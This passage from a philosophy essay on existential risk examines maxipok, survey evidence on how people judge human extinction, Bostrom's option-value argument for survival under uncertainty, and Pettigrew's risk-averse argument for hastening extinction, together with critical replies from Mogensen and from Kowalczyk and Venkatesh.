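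### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

One reply to the example of the world government is that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and a single failure does not refute a rule of thumb. It should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules that people could follow. Maxipok may also make agreement easier, since rival governments can agree not to destroy the world without agreeing on which values should shape it.

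MacAskill and Assadi state a stronger version of maxipok, under which any action that is close to the best overall, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, must also be nearly as close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe. Their objections to this version are persuasive but do not prove that people would do better by following their alternative, which is to avoid harmful forms of permanence and improve any that occur. A defender of maxipok could reply that most permanent mistakes would destroy over nine-tenths of the future's value and would therefore count as existential catastrophes.

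The reply works less well if survival itself may be bad. A rule of thumb is useful if its errors are rare and fairly small. But if the expected value of survival is negative, maxipok is wrong whenever it is used to argue for preventing extinction, which is its main use.

### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people's judgements about extinction depend on how good the future would be. They adapted Parfit's three outcomes, asking participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction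 uniquely bad.

The researchers also tried four variations. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. In the third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fourth, they described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

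| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The American and Oxford studies repeated the British one, and the main pattern held in both. Only the sterility effect did not clearly replicate, because the difference from the basic question was not statistically significant among Americans. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term, but care about the quality of the future once they consider it.

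However, the quality of the future may not explain all of the rise from 23 to 77 per cent. The description of a very good future also assured participants that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, neither of which the basic question mentioned. The experiments also had no version in which the future would be terrible, so they cannot show how many people would prefer extinction in that case.

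In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. On average they expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Most of the people devoted to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad without being told how good the future would be, but they may have assumed it would be good.

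## Preventing extinction while unsure that existence is good

Modest changes to uncertain assumptions can turn the estimated value of humanity's future from positive to negative. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that uncertainty about value is itself a reason to prevent extinction. If he is right, people who regard the survival assumption as unproven still have good reason to keep humanity going. This argument does not depend on consent, unlike Moya's argument that pessimists should resist an extinction that nobody has chosen.

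### Keeping options open

Bostrom thinks our present understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. Wiser successors could judge better what to aim for, but extinction is permanent and would leave nobody to make that judgement. Survival therefore has "option value", the value of being able to choose later with better information.

He illustrates the danger of choosing too early with a genie who grants humanity a future that only seems best. If that future is permanent, people who later learn more cannot change it. Someone in 1700 might have wished for plentiful food and a single true religion without thinking to ask for an end to slavery.

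The genie example is a warning to convinced pessimists, who might wish for a painless end and be wrong, since extinction rules out every good future. The warning also applies to survival, which could lead to a permanent dystopia with no chance of either a good future or a merciful end. The argument therefore favours survival only if it is likely enough that our successors can find out whether existence is worth having, that they would act on the answer, and that bad futures stay reversible until then.

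### How likely a way out must be

Suppose the future is worth 100 with a probability of 0.4 and −100 with a probability of 0.6, and extinction is worth 0. If there is no way out of a bad future, survival has an expected value of −20. Now let q be the probability that successors end a bad future before its harm is done, which makes it worth 0. The expected value of survival becomes

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × (1 − q) × 100 = 60q − 20

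Survival is then better than extinction only if q is greater than one third. If q is one half, survival is worth 10, so a person can expect the future to be bad and still consistently want humanity to survive. Besides uncertainty, this result requires some confidence in our successors, which takes the place of confidence that life is good. For someone who was 90 per cent sure that the future would be bad, survival would be better only if q were above about 89 per cent.

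The formula assumes that successors act before any harm is done. If people have to live through part of a bad future to learn that it is bad, q must be higher.

| Harm done before a bad future ends | Survival is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 70 | No value of q is high enough |

Successors might also end a good future by mistake. If q is one half and no harm is done in the meantime, a one-in-four chance of that mistake reduces the value of survival from 10 to 0.

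### Whether successors would know, and whether they would stop

Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine a narrower option, in which later people decide not to settle space. They say that these people would make a better decision than we could only if they had better values, a better understanding of what settlement would be like, or more willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. To refrain from settling space, they would have to reach a high enough standard in all three. If they had an independent 70 per cent chance of reaching each standard, their chance of reaching all three would be 34 per cent, barely more than the third that the example requires.

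More knowledge could settle some relevant facts, such as whether insects feel pain, but it is less clear that it would settle how much happiness, if any, can make up for torture. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* doubts that reflection would lead humanity to the right answer, because even after long thought, people might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or believe in severe punishment. The commenter would sooner trust a wiser version of themselves with the decision than trust humanity as a whole.

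Successors who learned that human existence is not good might still not end it, because of the personal reasons to continue that Handfield describes. Ending humanity by choice would also require almost everyone's agreement, since one determined group could keep it going.

Reversibility is the weakest of the three conditions. A dictator who profits from a terrible regime won't want to end it, and the victims can't. The forum post raises the question of why a world would be so bad in the first place if its people could reflect and coordinate well enough to stop. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who writes about views that prioritize preventing suffering and argues that the option-value argument relies on careful altruists being in control, in which case most bad futures would already have been averted. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's point that if people settled space before reflecting together,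 the distances between settlements could make coordination very hard. If values and institutions become permanent this century, as *Beyond Existential Risk* warns they might, there will be little time to reflect first.

A single figure for q can therefore be misleading. Suppose that the 0.6 probability of a bad future consists of a 0.5 probability of a disappointing one worth −20 and a 0.1 probability of a tyranny worth −500. Bad futures are still worth −100 on average. Successors would end the disappointing future with a probability of 0.8, but they would never end the tyranny. The overall chance of ending a bad future is then two thirds, and the formula gives survival a value of 20. The correct value is −12, because the future that successors would never end is much worse than the one they might.

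Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion. Their model gives the option a small positive value, which was 0.07 when they assumed a 90 per cent chance that the future's value was between −0.9 and 0.9. Gloor also thinks that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. The forum post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, but does not recommend raising the risk of extinction. Improving the future would also make the option more valuable, since successors are more likely to use it well in a free and peaceful world.

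### When the expected value is positive but the risk is too great

The calculations so far rank choices by expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, questions this method. Many longtermists, who give priority to ensuring a long and good future, think we must do whatever has the highest expected value. Pettigrew replies that a theory of value identifies the best outcomes but does not settle how to choose when we do not know which outcome will follow.

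His example is a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems quite reasonable to prefer the first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak devised a rule that allows for such caution. It starts with the value of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, it adds the improvement over the outcome just below, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, and Sheila's gamble is worth only 0.5² × 100 = 25.

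Now suppose that the future is worth 100 with a probability of 0.6 and −100 with a probability of 0.4. Its expected value is 20, so it is better than an extinction worth 0. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², its value is

−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28

A certain, painless extinction is still worth 0, so the rule ranks it above survival. The rule favours survival only if the good future has a probability above about 71 per cent. Someone who follows the rule can therefore accept that the future will probably be good and has positive expected value, but still prefer extinction.

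Pettigrew's own model has four possible futures and measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The weights in the last column follow from his figures if r(p) = p^1.5, which represents less caution than p².

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 3 in 100 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
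| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 15 in 100 million |

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can support the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction less likely by one in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful end and makes extinction more likely by the same amount. The donor can also do nothing. Supporting the Happy Future Fund has the highest expected value, adding about a billion units. The cautious rule ranks the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last. Mogensen calculates that, on these figures, the rule ranks extinction above survival whenever the exponent is above about 1.38.

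As the table shows, the reversal happens mostly because the rule divides the tiny probability of the long happy future by more than 300, while it raises the probability of the miserable one by only half. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but ends up with only about a fifth of its weight. Willingness to settle for fewer birds is weak evidence for discounting remote possibilities so heavily. This objection does not apply to the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

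Pettigrew also argues for the stronger conclusion that even people who do not mind risk should support the Quiet End Foundation. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader cannot consult the others and must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are cautious about risk and would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend. He infers that when a choice could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious. Since most people are cautious about risk, a choice on behalf of future generations should probably be cautious too.

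### What the conclusion tests

If the premises together imply that we should hasten human extinction, anyone who finds this unacceptable has to give up one of them. They could reject the claim that misery can be as bad as happiness is good, the claim that morality is only about producing good outcomes, the use of Buchak's rule for moral choices, or the probabilities. Pettigrew expects many readers to blame the longtermists' theory of value or their consequentialism. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about the right overall conclusion. He does not want to change where anyone donates, and hopes only that people will think harder about risk.

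Pettigrew considers several changes to the premises. If art and science add value beyond the pleasure they give, they make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the better choice if they multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5, but with an exponent of 1.6, even multiplying it by 8 is not enough. One could also hold, as Frick does, that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Pettigrew replies that humanity is valuable because of what it can do, and that in the miserable future it never does those things.

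### Replies to Pettigrew

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) think the climbers' leader should descend for a simpler reason: people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is.

They add that deferring to future people's attitudes to risk fails when our choices determine who those people are. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can have a different child in her thirties who is certain to be fairly satisfied but will grow up to love risk. If she has the cautious child, that child's attitude implies that she should have waited. If she waits, the other child's attitude implies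 that she should have taken the gamble, so deferring to the child makes either choice wrong. This is a strong objection to Pettigrew's claim about what everyone should do, but it does not affect donors who are cautious themselves and rely on their own attitude.

Mogensen challenges the assumption that extinction is the safe option, since animals would probably outlive us and other beings might take our place. Even if the Earth became lifeless, we would still not know how much happiness and suffering there is elsewhere, and under Buchak's rule that uncertainty can change which option is better. Suppose a cautious person with r(p) = p² can add 2 units of welfare to the world for certain, or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. Considered alone, the gamble is worth 1.75, so the certain gain is better. But if the welfare already in the world might be 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6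 and 0.2, the total is worth 5.57 with the gamble and 5.4 with the certain gain, so the gamble is better.

Mogensen adds background uncertainty of this kind to Pettigrew's model. He supposes a 60 per cent chance that there is no life elsewhere, a 20 per cent chance of 10²⁵ units of happiness, and a 20 per cent chance of an equal amount of suffering. The cautious rule then favours survival even with an exponent of 21. He calls these figures crude, but they show that Pettigrew's result is fragile. The rule also makes the case for saving humanity depend on how distant aliens might be faring, which is strange because nothing we do affects them.

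In the 0.6 and 0.4 example, expected value gives 20 and Buchak's rule gives −28. Someone equally confident in each could average the results to get −4, so extinction would still rank higher. Mogensen points out that such averaging is appropriate only if the rival to expected value requires caution. If it merely permits caution, maximising expected value is the safer policy, because it is permissible on both views.

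Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical reply is that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Work against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming could make such a future less likely and also help people now. If two policies reduced the chance of misery equally, the one that led to better futures would be preferable to the one that led to extinction, however cautious we were. Voluntary extinction would require almost everyone to cooperate, and violent attempts might leave survivors in a worse world.

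This is a convincing reason not to support anything like the Quiet End Foundation in practice, but it does not show that a cautious person should prevent a painless extinction that is already coming. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options.

### Caution and the value of waiting

Buchak's rule also weakens Bostrom's argument. In the earlier example, where the future had a 0.4 probability of being good, successors needed a one in three chance of ending a bad future in time. With r(p) = p², they need about an 86 per cent chance.

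Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case in which waiting makes things worse by the rule's own standard. Two planets are inhabited, ours and another. Either both will become utopias, worth 100 each, with probability 0.7, or both will become dystopias, worth −100 each, with probability 0.3. A cautious person with r(p) = p² values this gamble at −2 per planet and would rather have both planets empty. Humanity can die out now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet as well, and then die out.

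Under the rule, dying out now has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5, even though waiting seems better because it might prevent a second gamble that the person thinks nobody should take. Waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty. This cuts the weight of the worst outcome from 0.51 to about 0.28, but it cuts the weight of the best outcome even more, from 0.49 to about 0.12. Someone who follows this rule may have no reason to keep humanity alive long enough to help elsewhere, although someone who aimed to prevent great suffering would have one.
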